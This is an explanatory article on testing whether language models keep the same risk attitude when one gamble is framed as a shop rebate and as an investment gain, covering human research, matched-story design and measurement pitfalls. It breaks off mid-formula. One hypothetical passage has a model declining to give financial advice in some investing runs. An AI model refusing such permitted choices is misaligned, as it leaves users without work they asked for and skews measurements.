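# Testing whether language models choose consistently when the same decision appears in different domains

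## What the test asks, and how consistent people are

People now use large language models to make or recommend decisions, many of them risky, such as which subscription to buy or how to invest savings. Researchers usually study how a model handles risk by offering it gambles and recording its picks. To test consistency across domains, they write the same gamble into two or more settings, such as shopping and investing, and compare the model's choices.

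A choice between a sure $40 and a 50 percent chance of $100 can be presented in different domains. In a shop version, a customer who has just bought a washing machine can take a $40 cash rebate or a scratch card with a 50 percent chance of a $100 cash rebate. In an investment version, a saver can close a position for a $40 gain or hold it for another hour, with equal chances of gaining $100 or nothing. The money arrives the same day in both versions.

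Suppose a model picks the scratch card for the customer and the sure $40 for the saver. The amounts and odds can't explain the difference, so either the story changed the choice or the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Whether a difference caused by the story is a fault depends on why it arises.

### Terms and a worked example

The *structure* of a decision is everything that fixes its consequences: the available actions, the outcomes, the probabilities, who benefits and when. Its *surface* is the story, setting and wording around them. The rebate and the investment gain are *matched choices*, meaning choices with the same structure and different surfaces. (Writing a pair that truly match is harder than it looks, since a story can smuggle in extra consequences.)

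The *expected value* (EV) of a gamble is its average outcome, weighted by probability. Here that is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. The *certainty equivalent* (CE) is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. A tester can find it by raising the sure amount step by step until the chooser switches from the gamble to the sure amount. If a model prefers the gamble to a sure $35 but prefers a sure $45 to the gamble, its CE is between $35 and $45.

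The *risk premium* puts this on a common scale:

risk premium = (CE − EV) / EV

A model that is indifferent at $40 has a risk premium of (40 − 50) / 50 = −0.20. It is *risk-averse* because it would give up a fifth of the expected value to avoid the risk. A model that is indifferent at $55 has a premium of +0.10 and is *risk-seeking*. *Risk attitude* means this willingness to trade expected gain for certainty or for a gamble.

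A single choice only puts a bound on a model's certainty equivalent. The model that took the scratch card over a sure $40 has a certainty equivalent of at least $40, which could be $45 or $70. It may well be risk-averse in both settings, but less so in the shop. A tester needs the certainty equivalent in each setting to know how far apart the two attitudes are.

*Stability* means giving the same answer when a task is repeated, reordered or reworded. *Consistency* means showing the same attitude when the domain or setting changes. A model that took the scratch card in all of 100 runs and the sure investment gain in all of another 100 would be perfectly stable but quite inconsistent. An unstable model is harder to judge, because its run-to-run noise can look like a difference between domains.

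Consistent choices also aren't necessarily correct. No risk premium is right for everybody, and standard economic theory treats a person's risk attitude as a matter of taste. But some choices are mistakes under any taste, such as preferring a sure $30 to a sure $40, and a model can make them in every domain. A model that always picks the first option would even score well on a carelessly designed test of consistency.

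This matters to anyone who tests a model in one domain and deploys it in another. A developer might measure a model's caution on money gambles, find it mildly risk-averse, and then use it to book travel. The measurement is a good guide to how the model will book travel only if its attitude to risk is similar in both domains. Research on people gives some reason to doubt that it will be. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, reviewed earlier measures of human risk attitudes and concluded that they predicted choices poorly in domains they did not cover.

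### What people do across domains

Weber and colleagues built one of the questionnaires known as DOSPERT, short for Domain-Specific Risk-Taking. It covers financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to do things like try bungee jumping, cheat on an exam or co-sign a friend's car loan. The researchers gave 101 items to 560 undergraduates at Ohio State University and kept the ten in each domain that correlated best with the other items in their group. A month later, 121 of the students answered again.

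Weber and colleagues classified 116 returning students as risk-seeking, neutral or risk-averse in each of five domains. A student was risk-seeking in a domain if their score was more than one standard deviation above the average, risk-averse if it was more than one standard deviation below, and neutral otherwise. Nobody was risk-averse in all five domains, and only four students were risk-seeking in all five. The researchers considered this strong evidence that risk taking depends on the domain.

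Those two counts make people look less consistent than they were. The cut-offs put about 70 percent of the sample in the neutral band of each domain, so it would be rare for anyone to be labelled "averse" in every domain. A fairer comparison is with the pattern that would appear if a person's label in one domain were unrelated to their label in another. The right-hand column below shows that pattern, calculated by multiplying the shares that Weber and colleagues report for each domain.

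| Pattern across the five domains | People observed | Expected if domains were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Averse in all | 0 | fewer than 1 |
| Averse in some, neutral in others | 39 | 32 |
| Neutral in all | 41 | 19 |
| Neutral in some, seeking in others | 30 | 32 |
| Seeking in all | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| Averse in at least one and seeking in at least one | 2 | 33 |

Only two people were bold in one domain and cautious in another, compared with about 33 expected by chance. The researchers chose the returning students to span the full range of total scores, which probably inflates the agreement somewhat. Still, when a person's results differed between domains, they usually showed a leaning in one and none in another, and hardly ever opposite leanings.

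Part of any gap between the students' financial and recreational scores must come from instability within a domain, because their financial scores changed considerably in a month. Those scores correlated only 0.44 with the same students' financial scores a month earlier, compared with 0.80 for recreational risks (1 would mean the same ordering of people with the same spacing, and 0 would mean no relation).

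In a further study, 357 students answered 64 items, from which the researchers selected 40 for a final version that split financial risk into investing and gambling. The scores for investing and gambling correlated just 0.33 with each other, although both concern money. Investing and health risks correlated 0.04, while health and ethical risks reached 0.61. A domain as broad as "finance" may therefore be too coarse a unit for a test. (Anyone who wants to use the instrument should take the shorter revision that Blais and Weber (2006) published in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*. Weber's website, on its *DOSPERT Scale* page, lists the 40-item original as no longer recommended.)

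DOSPERT has a limit that matters a great deal for the comparison with models: its items are not matched choices. No one tells the respondent the odds of injury in a bungee jump, or how much the thrill is worth. Two people with the same dislike of danger will answer differently if one of them thinks the rope is safe. Weber and colleagues examined this directly. They had respondents rate the risks and benefits of each activity too, and then fitted an equation for each person in each domain:

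likelihood of doing it = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

The coefficient b measures a person's attitude to the risk they perceive. By this measure, 99 of the 116 people were risk-averse in all or most domains, and nobody was risk-seeking in all of them. Much of what looked like boldness came from people who thought an activity was safe or rewarding. But people who were strongly risk-averse in one domain were no more likely than anyone else to be strongly risk-averse in another.

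### Real choices about insurance and shopping

People's answers to a questionnaire may not match what they actually do. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) instead examined real choices made by 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa in 2004. Each employee made five insurance choices (health, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability) and one investment choice, the share of contributions to a 401(k) pension account that went into nearly risk-free funds. All six choices concerned only money, and the options in each could be ranked from safest to riskiest. The researchers then checked whether employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one choice also did so in the others.

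Employees' choices were modestly consistent across domains, with an average correlation of 0.19 between pairs of choices. Similar choices were more closely correlated, at 0.59 for the two kinds of disability insurance and 0.40 for health and drug cover. The pension choice correlated with the insurance choices at only 0.03 to 0.06. Although these correlations are low, an employee's other insurance choices had about four times the predictive power of detailed demographic information for a given insurance choice. Einav and colleagues also estimated that a single risk attitude could explain all six choices for about 30 percent of employees, if the overall level of caution was allowed to differ between domains.

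*Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) drops that last, lenient condition and tests whether households showed the same *level* of risk aversion in their home and car insurance. It uses their choice of deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays itself; a low deductible costs more in premiums and leaves less risk. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of one stable level, and many households appeared more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars. This inference relies on a model in which households judge their own odds of a claim objectively. A family that overestimated the chance of a burst pipe would look more risk-averse about its home even if it wasn't. The researchers report that the result held under several alternative assumptions.

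People's consistency depends on the size of the stakes as well as the domain. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductible choices in three property coverages with their limit choices in two liability coverages. The ranking of households by willingness to bear risk stayed the same across contexts with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across contexts with very different stakes. A test that compares a $5 rebate with a $50,000 investment would therefore mix the effect of the stakes with the effect of the domain.

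The closest human parallel to comparing shopping and investing is *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), although it uses "consistency" in a different sense. Economists call a set of choices consistent if a single set of preferences could have produced all of them, whatever those preferences are. Someone who buys meat when vegetables were affordable, and later buys vegetables when the same meat was affordable and cheaper, may be inconsistent in this sense. The study scored 1,055 supermarket customers on the consistency of their meat and vegetable purchases over two years, and of 22 experimental decisions about splitting money between two risky accounts. The two scores did not correlate, although scores on different tasks within the experimental setting correlated moderately. These results don't show whether bold investors are also bold shoppers,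 but they do mean that how consistently a person chooses can depend on the setting.

### A general factor alongside domain differences

The largest battery of measures seems at first to show the opposite. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk taking in a daylong session. The measures were questionnaires about people's own inclinations, tasks such as lotteries (mostly with real money at stake), and counts of risky habits like smoking. Frey and colleagues then fitted a model in which each measure reflects one general factor, common to all, plus specific factors that only some of the measures share. According to a University of Basel summary, the general factor accounts for 61 percent of the explained variance, which is the variation captured by all the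 factors together, so its share of the total variation in people's scores is smaller. The general factor was also highly reliable in people who repeated the measures six months later.

But the individual measures agreed poorly. The questionnaire measures had an average correlation of 0.20 with each other, and the tasks only 0.08. When the researchers ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each task, the rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would.

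Simple arithmetic reconciles these results. If *k* measures correlate *r* with each other on average, the share of the variance in their combined score that reflects what they have in common is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For a single questionnaire measure with *r* = 0.20, that share is 20 percent. For all 22 questionnaire measures together it is about 85 percent, because the common part adds up while the parts peculiar to each measure cancel out. For the nine task measures at *r* = 0.08 it is only about 44 percent. So a real general tendency can coexist with large differences from one choice to the next, and a tester who looks at two choices will mostly see the differences. (Some of what questionnaires have in common may be people's habits in filling in questionnaires, which could explain why the tasks fit in so badly.)

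The general tendency has practical use. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond money*, gave 304 adults the DOSPERT questionnaire and then 120 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, one of which they paid out. A general risk attitude, estimated from all the domains, predicted people's risk premiums in the money task better than their attitude to investing did. (Reeck and colleagues give risk aversion a positive sign and measure the extra expected value that a person demands. Someone indifferent between $40 and a gamble worth $50 on average scores +25 percent on their scale and −0.20 on the one used here.)

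A general factor and domain differences can also both be real because correlations compare people's *ranks*, which can stay the same while levels change. This bears directly on language models. Suppose Ann and Ben face the $100 gamble. Ann is indifferent at $55 as a shopper and $45 as an investor, while Ben is indifferent at $45 as a shopper and $35 as an investor. Ann is bolder than Ben in both domains, so the rankings agree perfectly, but both people are $10 more cautious as investors. Einav and colleagues note that their results leave room for such a shift across a whole population.

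A developer about to deploy a particular model needs to know whether that model's own certainty equivalent changes with the domain, not how the model ranks against others. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum applied this stricter test to households' insurance choices. Most of the reassuring evidence about people concerns ranks.

People also differ in how consistent they are. Soane and Chmiel (2005), in *Are risk preferences consistent?*, studied academics, chess players, firefighters, mountaineers and City traders. Some participants had the same risk preference in work, health and personal finance, while others' preferences depended on the domain. Most of the consistent participants were risk-averse.

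Most people in these studies did not choose with perfect consistency across domains, so expecting it from a model sets a higher standard than they met. The human figures can't be used as a pass mark either, because they come largely from choices whose odds, stakes and benefits differed along with the story. Matched choices hold those things fixed, so the gap between domains should be smaller.

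## Writing the same choice for two domains

A tester can write a matched pair in five steps: name the principle under test, write the bare gamble, list what must stay fixed, write a story for each domain, and check that both stories still contain the gamble. Starting with the stories makes the work harder, because a tester writing a vivid brokerage scene soon adds a nervous client, a deadline and a commission, any of which could change the choice.

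The principle comes first because it determines which differences between the stories matter. For shopping and investing, the principle could be that a model choosing for one customer, on one day, over gains of up to $100, should take the same risks whether a shop or a broker pays the money. This is deliberately narrow, because a principle of equal caution in all financial matters would also cover pensions and mortgages. There are good reasons for extra care with those, so a model could make good choices and still violate the broader principle.

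### When two stories contain the same choice

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give an exact condition for games between two players. Let uᵢ(a₁, a₂) be player i's payoff in the abstract game when the players take actions a₁ and a₂, and let vᵢ be that player's payoff in the story. The story is a *payoff-equivalent* framing of the game if there are one-to-one relabellings of the actions, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, such that for both players and every pair of actions

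vᵢ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a player who defects against a cooperator receives 10 and leaves the other player 2. A story about rival firms might rename "cooperate" as "hold the price" and "defect" as "undercut". A firm that undercuts a rival that holds the price must receive 10 and the rival 2, and the payoffs for the other three combinations of choices must match as well.

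A single chooser faces chance instead of an opponent, so the condition has to preserve probabilities. It also has to preserve who gets the money and when, since both are part of the structure. An outcome *o* is therefore an amount, a recipient and a date taken together. Let P(o | a) be the probability of that outcome after action *a* in the bare gamble, and Q the same probability in the story. The story is payoff-equivalent if some one-to-one relabelling ℓ of the actions gives

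Q(o | ℓ(a)) = P(o | a) for every action *a* and every outcome *o*

This is stricter than many tests of strategy need. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides stories for 144 two-player games and replaces the numerical payoffs with states or rewards that suit the characters. This works because those games depend only on how each player ranks the four possible results. The same substitution would not work for a test of risk attitude. If a holiday, a meal and nothing replace $100, $40 and $0, the ranking stays the same, but nobody can calculate the gamble's average payoff.

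Summary statistics can also leave a gamble's outcomes unspecified. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 percent. If returns follow a bell curve, that portfolio loses money about 27 percent of the time. But a 26 percent chance of gaining 45 percent, and otherwise nothing, has almost exactly the same two statistics and never loses money. Buchanan and Foster analyse the choices with a formula that uses only those two numbers, so this difference doesn't matter within their model. A tester who wants to present the same gamble in a shop setting should list the outcomes and their odds.

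Payoff equivalence is necessary for a matched pair but not sufficient, because it covers only the payoffs that the story states. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compare a business meeting with a conversation between friends who hope to compromise, using the same numbers in both. Friends usually care about each other's payoffs, though, so a player might reasonably value "10 for me and 2 for you" less among friends than among rivals. They also allow that a model could cooperate because it expects cooperation in return, follows a social norm, or has learned to associate cooperation with that kind of story.

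### A shop and a broker

Without a story, the choice is between a sure $S and a 50 percent chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. S rises from $5 to $95 in $5 steps, which makes 19 questions for each story. A twentieth question, with S at $100, can check whether the model understood the choice. The sure option then can't do worse than the gamble and might do better, so a model that still gambles has probably misread the question.

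Both versions of the choice must keep the same amounts, odds, recipient, dates, number of times the offer comes, and effect on the customer's own money. The instructions in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) help with this by stating that the listed outcomes are exhaustive and that the dollar amounts are changes to the model's wealth. Otherwise, a model may assume further outcomes are possible, or interpret "$100" as $100 in total rather than $100 more than before.

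The shopping story could then read:

> Dana has just spent $200 on a basket of household goods, which she will keep whatever happens. The shop offers her a choice of two cash rebates, payable at noon tomorrow. Option A is a rebate of $S. Option B is a 50% chance of a $100 rebate and a 50% chance of no rebate. Dana will get this offer only once. There are no other outcomes, fees or taxes. Choose for Dana.

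And the investing story:

> Dana has just placed $200 with a broker for one day, and she will get all of it back whatever happens. The broker offers her a choice of two cash gains, payable at noon tomorrow. Option A is a gain of $S. Option B is a 50% chance of a $100 gain and a 50% chance of no gain. Dana will get this offer only once. There are no other outcomes, fees or taxes. Choose for Dana.

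The sure $S becomes a fixed rebate in one story and a fixed gain in the other, and the gamble becomes an uncertain rebate or gain. Both stories pay cash rather than store credit because Dana might have much less use for a second $50 of credit than for the first, and she would then prefer the smaller sure rebate even if risk didn't bother her. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that their own tests can't separate this motive from risk aversion.

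Even this pair doesn't match exactly, because the shopper ends the day with a basket of goods and the investor with $200 in cash. Only the changes in their wealth are the same. A tester can remove this difference by having Dana buy the basket and start with the same bank balance in both stories.

A more serious problem is that a rebate can look like a smaller expense instead of a gain. People often take more risks to reduce a loss than to increase a gain, and a model with the same tendency would gamble more in the shop story because of this framing, not because the story is about shopping. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) isolates this effect by describing the same probabilities in terms of gains in one query and losses in another. A tester can similarly add a third story, in which the shop pays Dana a cash prize unrelated to her bill.

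The broker's offer is also much harder to believe. Shops sometimes give back 20 percent of the price, but a guaranteed 20 percent gain in one day, with no risk to the deposit, sounds like fraud. Raising the deposit to $20,000 would make a $40 gain more plausible without changing any payoff, but the two stories would then mention very different sums. Neither version is clearly better, so it makes sense to run both.

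A search of the literature found no published test designed like Dana's two offers, which present a language model with identical payoffs once as a shopping choice and once as an investing choice. The closest is *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3.5-Turbo divide 100 points between two items at changing prices. In one set of 25 tasks the items were two risky assets, and in another they were meat and tomatoes. Choosing between meat and tomatoes resembles shopping, but it involves no chance, so it can't reveal an attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote six realistic scenarios about human affairs, including one about investing but none about shopping. Buchanan and Foster used only portfolios, and they name other domains as the next question.

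### Changing one feature at a time

Changing a detail in Dana's stories is the easiest way to see why it is there. Each change below alters only the broker's story and gives a sensible chooser a reason to treat it differently from the shop's.

Changing the time horizon can change the choice. Suppose Option A still pays tomorrow but Option B pays in ten years. For someone who discounts future money at 5 percent a year, $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today, so the gamble is worth about $31 on average. Dana could then prefer a sure $35 without being risk-averse. Delaying both payments equally would distort the choice less, since both would lose value in proportion, but she would still have to consider whether the broker will be in business.

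Compounding can make a risk-neutral chooser look risk-seeking. Suppose the $200 stays with the broker for two days and the gains are reinvested. Option A earns 25 percent a day. Option B earns either 50 percent a day or nothing, and one coin toss sets the rate for both days. Both options average 25 percent a day, but Option A turns $200 into $312.50, while Option B turns it into either $450 or $200, an average of $325. Someone who cares only about the average final amount should pick Option B, and a tester who compares daily rates would mistake that for a preference for risk.

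A phrase that is harmless in one domain can introduce a possible loss of the deposit in another. In a shop, "a 50 percent chance of $100 back, otherwise nothing" is clear. In an investment, "otherwise nothing" could mean either no gain or that Dana gets nothing back. Under the second reading, Option B becomes an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $200, an average loss of $50, so any sure gain is better on average. The broker's story therefore states that Dana will get all of her money back.

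Repetition makes gambling more attractive. If the broker makes the same offer on 100 days, with a new coin toss each day, always taking the sure $40 yields $4,000. Always gambling yields $5,000 on average, and the chance of ending up with less than $4,000 is only about 2 percent. Someone who would take the sure $40 once could reasonably gamble every time in a series of 100. Investing often suggests a long series of decisions, while a rebate on a washing machine does not, so the writer needs to state in both stories that the offer comes only once.

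Larger stakes tend to make recent models more cautious. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, the risk premiums of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from about −0.05 to about −0.15. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The effect of unequal stakes could therefore be mistaken for a difference between domains in some models but not others.

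A model's choice can also depend on who receives the payoff. In another of their experiments, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. Claude Opus 5 was indifferent at about 9.1 tokens when it chose for itself and at about 8.0 when it chose for a person. Scaled up to Dana's $100 gamble, that gap would be about $5.60, which is more than one step in S. The gap was larger for Kimi K3, but four of the nine models showed no meaningful shift. Part of the effect may be reasonable, because the model was told to estimate what the person would prefer, and people tend to be risk-averse. A tester who asks "which would you choose?" in the shop and "which should my client choose?" at the broker would wrongly attribute this difference to the investing domain.

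Fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, usually with prudence, and it can enter the story even when the beneficiary stays the same. Suppose the model is acting as Dana's licensed adviser. She still receives the money, but a failed gamble could now lead to a complaint against the adviser, which isn't a possible outcome in the shop's story. Scenarios often combine several of these features. When Claude Opus 5 chose the safer fund for a teachers' pension scheme in one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, its stated reasons included the long horizon, compounding and fiduciary duty, so we can't tell from that scenario which of them mattered.

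Finally, one story can make the arithmetic harder. The broker could offer "a return of 20 percent, or a 50 percent chance of a return of 50 percent" on $200. This is the same as offering a sure $40 or a 50 percent chance of $100, but the model has to do two multiplications first. Chen and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-Turbo suggests that this kind of rewording can affect choices. When they restated prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", the available options stayed the same, but the model's choices became significantly less consistent with any single set of preferences. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that earlier OpenAI models chose closer to the expected value when prompted to reason before answering. If a difference between the two stories disappears once both give plain dollar amounts, the arithmetic probably caused it.

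The altered stories are worth keeping as a separate test of whether a model notices changes that ought to matter. If it gives the same answers whether or not Dana might lose her $200, its consistency is not reassuring. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues make the same point about games, where a model can behave identically across stories because it ignores the game altogether.

### How closely two tasks match

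Published tests vary widely in how much they hold fixed across domains, which limits what their results can show. They fall into roughly three groups by how closely the two versions of a choice match.

| Grade of matching | What stays the same | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Identical payoffs | Amounts, odds, recipients and dates | Whether the story shifts the choice, and by how many dollars |
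| Shared sequence of decisions | The order and kind of steps, but not what the chooser gains | Whether a way of deciding recurs in another setting |
| Shared theme only | A general topic, such as risk | Whether the same models come out as relatively bold or cautious |

Identical payoffs allow the most direct comparison, because any difference in choices must come from the stories, their wording or noise. People can also choose differently across domains. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) cites a study by Hermanns and Kokot (2023) in which participants in seven European countries were more risk-averse in health scenarios than in equivalent scenarios about a bomb.

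Chen and colleagues' budget tasks used the same sequence of decisions for assets and foods. In both, the model divided 100 points between items 25 times, at randomly generated prices. Investigation games that keep their rules but change the case would also belong here if the value of solving the case changed too. Such tests can show whether a model follows the same procedure in each setting, such as always buying more of whatever is cheaper, but not how much bolder it is in one setting, because meat and risky assets don't have the same value.

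*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) illustrates the loosest grade. It compares six models on three tasks with substantially different structures and reports that five of the six kept nearly the same rank across tasks. This is evidence that the models differ in a lasting way, but ranks can't be used to detect a shift in caution that all the models share.

When two tasks have identical payoffs, a model may choose consistently just because it repeats the same calculation on the same numbers. Agreement between tasks with little in common can't be explained this way, so it is better evidence of a general tendency. Disagreement between such tasks is harder to interpret because it has too many possible explanations. A tester who wants to know whether a story changed a choice therefore needs identical payoffs, while one who wants to predict behaviour in unfamiliar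 settings also needs tasks that differ more.

### Checking the pair

Independent readers can judge whether the stories match better than the person who wrote them, who already knows which gamble they are meant to describe. Each reader should see only one story and write down the amounts, odds, recipients and dates for each option. If the answers don't reproduce the bare gamble, the story needs rewriting. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues set a similar standard for games, requiring every prompt to contain the payoffs or enough information to reconstruct them exactly.

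Readers should then say what else could happen to Dana, and whether they believe the offer. These open questions can catch differences that the formal condition misses. If half the readers of the broker story mention fraud and no readers of the shop story do, the stories differ in a way that matters, even though every number is the same. Human review is even more important when a model writes the stories. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write five stories for each of their 144 games, 720 in all, and had people review them.

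Testers should also check comprehension by asking the model questions about the choice. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo three questions about the format of the decisions and their consequences, 25 times each, and every answer was correct. For Dana's offers, a tester could ask how much money she will have tomorrow if Option B fails. Testers should ask these questions in separate conversations because they might influence the choice.

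A neutral control helps show which domain any remaining difference comes from. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* compares its scenarios with a version that contains only the mathematics. If a model's choices at the broker differ from that numeric baseline and its choices in the shop don't, the investing story is the one to examine. But the numeric version is also much shorter and has no person in it, so it is useful to add a story, as long as the other two, in which Dana receives a payment from an unnamed source.

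One story per domain is not enough, because a gap between a shopping story and an investing story could come from a single word rather than the domain. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a group vote, 20 times each. The models chose Option B in 4.3 percent of responses to one description and 68.8 percent of responses to the other. A tester therefore needs several stories for each domain, and should find the gap in most pairings of a shopping story with an investing story. Rewording each story within its domain also helps, because a gap between domains means little if rewording alone produces one of the same size. Buchanan and Foster did this by replacing "choose" with "select" and turning their sentences into a compact table.

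Famous problems are risky material because a model may have read both the problem and its discussion in training. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, studied the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. With a $2 prize for heads on the first toss, the average prize is

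½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which grows without limit, although most people would pay only a few dollars to play. Huang and Chen found that models often behaved like people in the original game and then shifted towards calculation in controlled variants of it. Recall of a well-known puzzle is one possible explanation, though their own conclusion is the broader one that a humanlike answer need not come from a humanlike process. If a tester put the famous version in one domain and a new variant in the other, that shift would look like an effect of the domain.

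Unfamiliar material reduces this risk. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. It told models that people prefer one of them, reversed the preference in a second version, and had the models choose between lotteries and safe amounts. No model could have read about Tenits before. Dana's test needs real domains, but it doesn't need a $100 coin toss, which appears in many textbooks. It could use a 50 percent chance of $84, with S in steps of $4, as long as both stories do. Those numbers are less familiar and hardly more difficult.

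Investing will be familiar to a model whatever the numbers are. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that training data probably contain specific advice about wise investing, and there is surely less written about whether to accept a scratch card from an appliance shop. If that advice makes a model more careful with Dana's $200 at the broker, the pair is still valid, because it is meant to detect this kind of influence.

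## Getting the model to choose

A tester can use four methods to put Dana's two offers to a model, and the choice of method can change the model's answers.

| Method | What the tester observes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder of sure amounts | The amount at which the model switches from the gamble to the sure payment | The model repeats earlier answers, switches in the middle out of habit, or picks by position |
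| Forced choice between two options | Which option the model picks, and sometimes how strongly it leans | A single choice only bounds the risk attitude, and labels can sway it |
| Division of a budget | How the model shifts its spending as prices change | A rule of thumb can pass for a preference |
| Agent in a simulated shop | What the model does over several steps | Ratings, page order and sales messages can drown out the choice under test |

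The ladder suits Dana's offers best because comparing domains requires a certainty equivalent in each. Studies using the other three methods show how much the format of a question can affect a model's choices.

### A ladder of sure amounts

Dana's 19 questions form a ladder, with the same gamble set against a sure amount that rises from one question to the next. Asking the model directly what sure amount would be as good as the gamble takes less effort, but the model might just calculate the expected value and reply "$50", which wouldn't show what it would choose.

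Each question needs its own conversation. A model that sees all 19 in a row can repeat its earlier answers, or switch at the midpoint just because it is the midpoint. In this ladder the midpoint is $50, which is also the gamble's expected value, so a model that switched there for that reason would look risk-neutral.

The tester should also ask each question many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose that in 20 runs per question, a model takes the gamble 18 times against a sure $35, 13 times against $40, 6 times against $45 and once against $50. Its share of gambles falls below one half between $40 and $45, and a straight line between those two points gives a certainty equivalent of about $42. Twenty runs is still a small sample, since a model that is exactly indifferent would take the gamble fewer than 8 times or more than 12 times in about a quarter of batches of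 20.

*Temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, affects how much the answers vary. A model that leans 55 to 45 towards the gamble takes it in about 55 percent of runs at a temperature of 1, but essentially every time at a temperature of 0. So repeated runs at 0 would make a nearly indifferent model look perfectly stable.

The order of the options can create a difference between domains where none exists. Suppose a model has the same certainty equivalent in both stories but also leans towards whichever option comes first. Its log-odds of gambling (the logarithm of the chance that it gambles divided by the chance that it doesn't) could then be

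log-odds = k × (CE − S) + b if the gamble comes first

log-odds = k × (CE − S) − b if the gamble comes second

where k is its sensitivity to each extra dollar and b is its lean towards the first option. The model appears indifferent at CE + b/k in the first case and at CE − b/k in the second. With k = 0.2 and b = 1, b/k is $5. If the gamble comes first in the shop and second at the broker, the model will look $10 bolder as a shopper. Running both orders equally often in each story and averaging the two switching points removes the error.

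A tester who discards refusals can miss a difference between domains. Suppose a model answers all 100 runs of the shop question and takes the sure rebate in 60. At the broker, it declines to give financial advice in 40 runs and takes the sure gain in 36 of the other 60. The share of sure choices among the answers is 60 percent in both domains, but the model treats the domains differently because it refuses only at the broker. If the tester had pressed it to choose in those 40 runs, the share at the broker could have been anywhere from 36 to 76 percent. Chen and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which failed to answer 4.7 percent of questions at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8 percent at a temperature of 1. They analysed only the valid answers.

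### Forced choice and internal scores

Each rung of a ladder is a forced choice between two options. Buchanan and Foster also used forced choices, but they varied the return and risk of both options at once and fitted a formula to hundreds of answers per model. They showed the model two annual portfolios, told it to reply with only A or B, and ended the prompt with "I choose Option", so the model's next *token* (a unit of text, here a single letter) was its decision. They ran each query in a separate session.

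A language model picks its next token by computing a score, or *logit*, for every token it knows. If the logits for "A" and "B" are u(A) and u(B), and τ is the temperature, the odds are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / τ)

Economists have used the same formula for people since the 1970s. In their version, each option has a utility plus a random disturbance, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Researchers must infer a person's utilities from choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the logits directly for the seven models with published parameters. For the five proprietary models, they mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times and estimated them from how often the model chose each option.

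The two formulas match exactly, but they do so for any token a model produces, whether or not the token expresses a preference. The match makes the logit a utility for the letter "A". To treat the logit as the value of portfolio A, a researcher has to assume that the letter itself doesn't affect the choice. Buchanan and Foster tested this assumption by offering the same portfolio under both letters, so that an unbiased model would split its choices evenly. Nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95 percent of the weight on one letter.

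Their correction is to ask every question twice, with the portfolios swapped between the letters. Let Δu be the logit for A minus the logit for B in the original layout, and Δu′ the same difference after the swap. The corrected preference is

Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu′)

Suppose Δu is 1.5 and Δu′ is 0.5. The model favours the letter A both times, so its choice of letter doesn't show which portfolio it prefers. The corrected figure is 0.5, a mild preference for the portfolio first labelled A, and the remaining 1.0 is bias towards the letter itself. The correction works as long as that bias is equally strong in both layouts of a question.

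After correction, every model favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. The models' preferences were also mostly transitive, meaning that a model that preferred X to Y and Y to Z also preferred X to Z. The share of cases where this held ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four of the models.

The models did much worse when a third portfolio joined the other two. This portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than either, so it should have left the odds between them alone. The score for this is

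2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

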